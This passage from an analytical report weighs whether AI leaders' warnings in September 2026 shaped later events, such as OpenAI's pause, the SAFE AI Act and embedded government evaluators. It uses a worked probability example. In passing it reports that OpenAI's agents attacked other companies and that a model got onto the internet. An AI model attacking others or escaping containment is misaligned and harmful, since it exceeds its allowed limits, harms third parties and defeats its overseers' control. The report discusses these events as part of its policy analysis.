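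The causes of the warnings could also have produced the later events on their own. Amodei wrote his essay because AI was advancing faster and because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. Both would have worried regulators, legislators and engineers even if he had said nothing. OpenAI's pause began eight days after the essay, but the company says it paused because a model had got onto the internet. Alarm may still have made OpenAI pause sooner, or made it more willing to disclose the pause.

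AI capabilities jumped over the same months. In November, Anthropic's newest model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record. Such a jump can lead to more warnings, more incidents and more proposals for laws at once. It also hides any slowing effect of the warnings. If warnings had cut the pace of progress by a tenth while automated research doubled it, progress would still have been 80% faster than before, so the warnings would seem to have failed.

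An event that was likely anyway is weak evidence about what caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong bills in Congress by December had an 80% chance if the September warnings mattered and a 60% chance, from the incidents alone, if they didn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the warnings mattered should be only 57% confident after seeing the bills.

The details of the proposals can be better evidence of what influenced them than their dates. A legislator may conclude from an incident that AI needs rules, but wouldn't get from it the idea of placing evaluators inside companies with an employee's access. Amodei asked for that on September 12, Altman promised it the same day, and Amodei wrote in November that the White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside companies. The warnings probably had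 some influence here, because they included a specific request. But the request came from a company leader and reached officials directly, so it is less clear that public alarm was needed.
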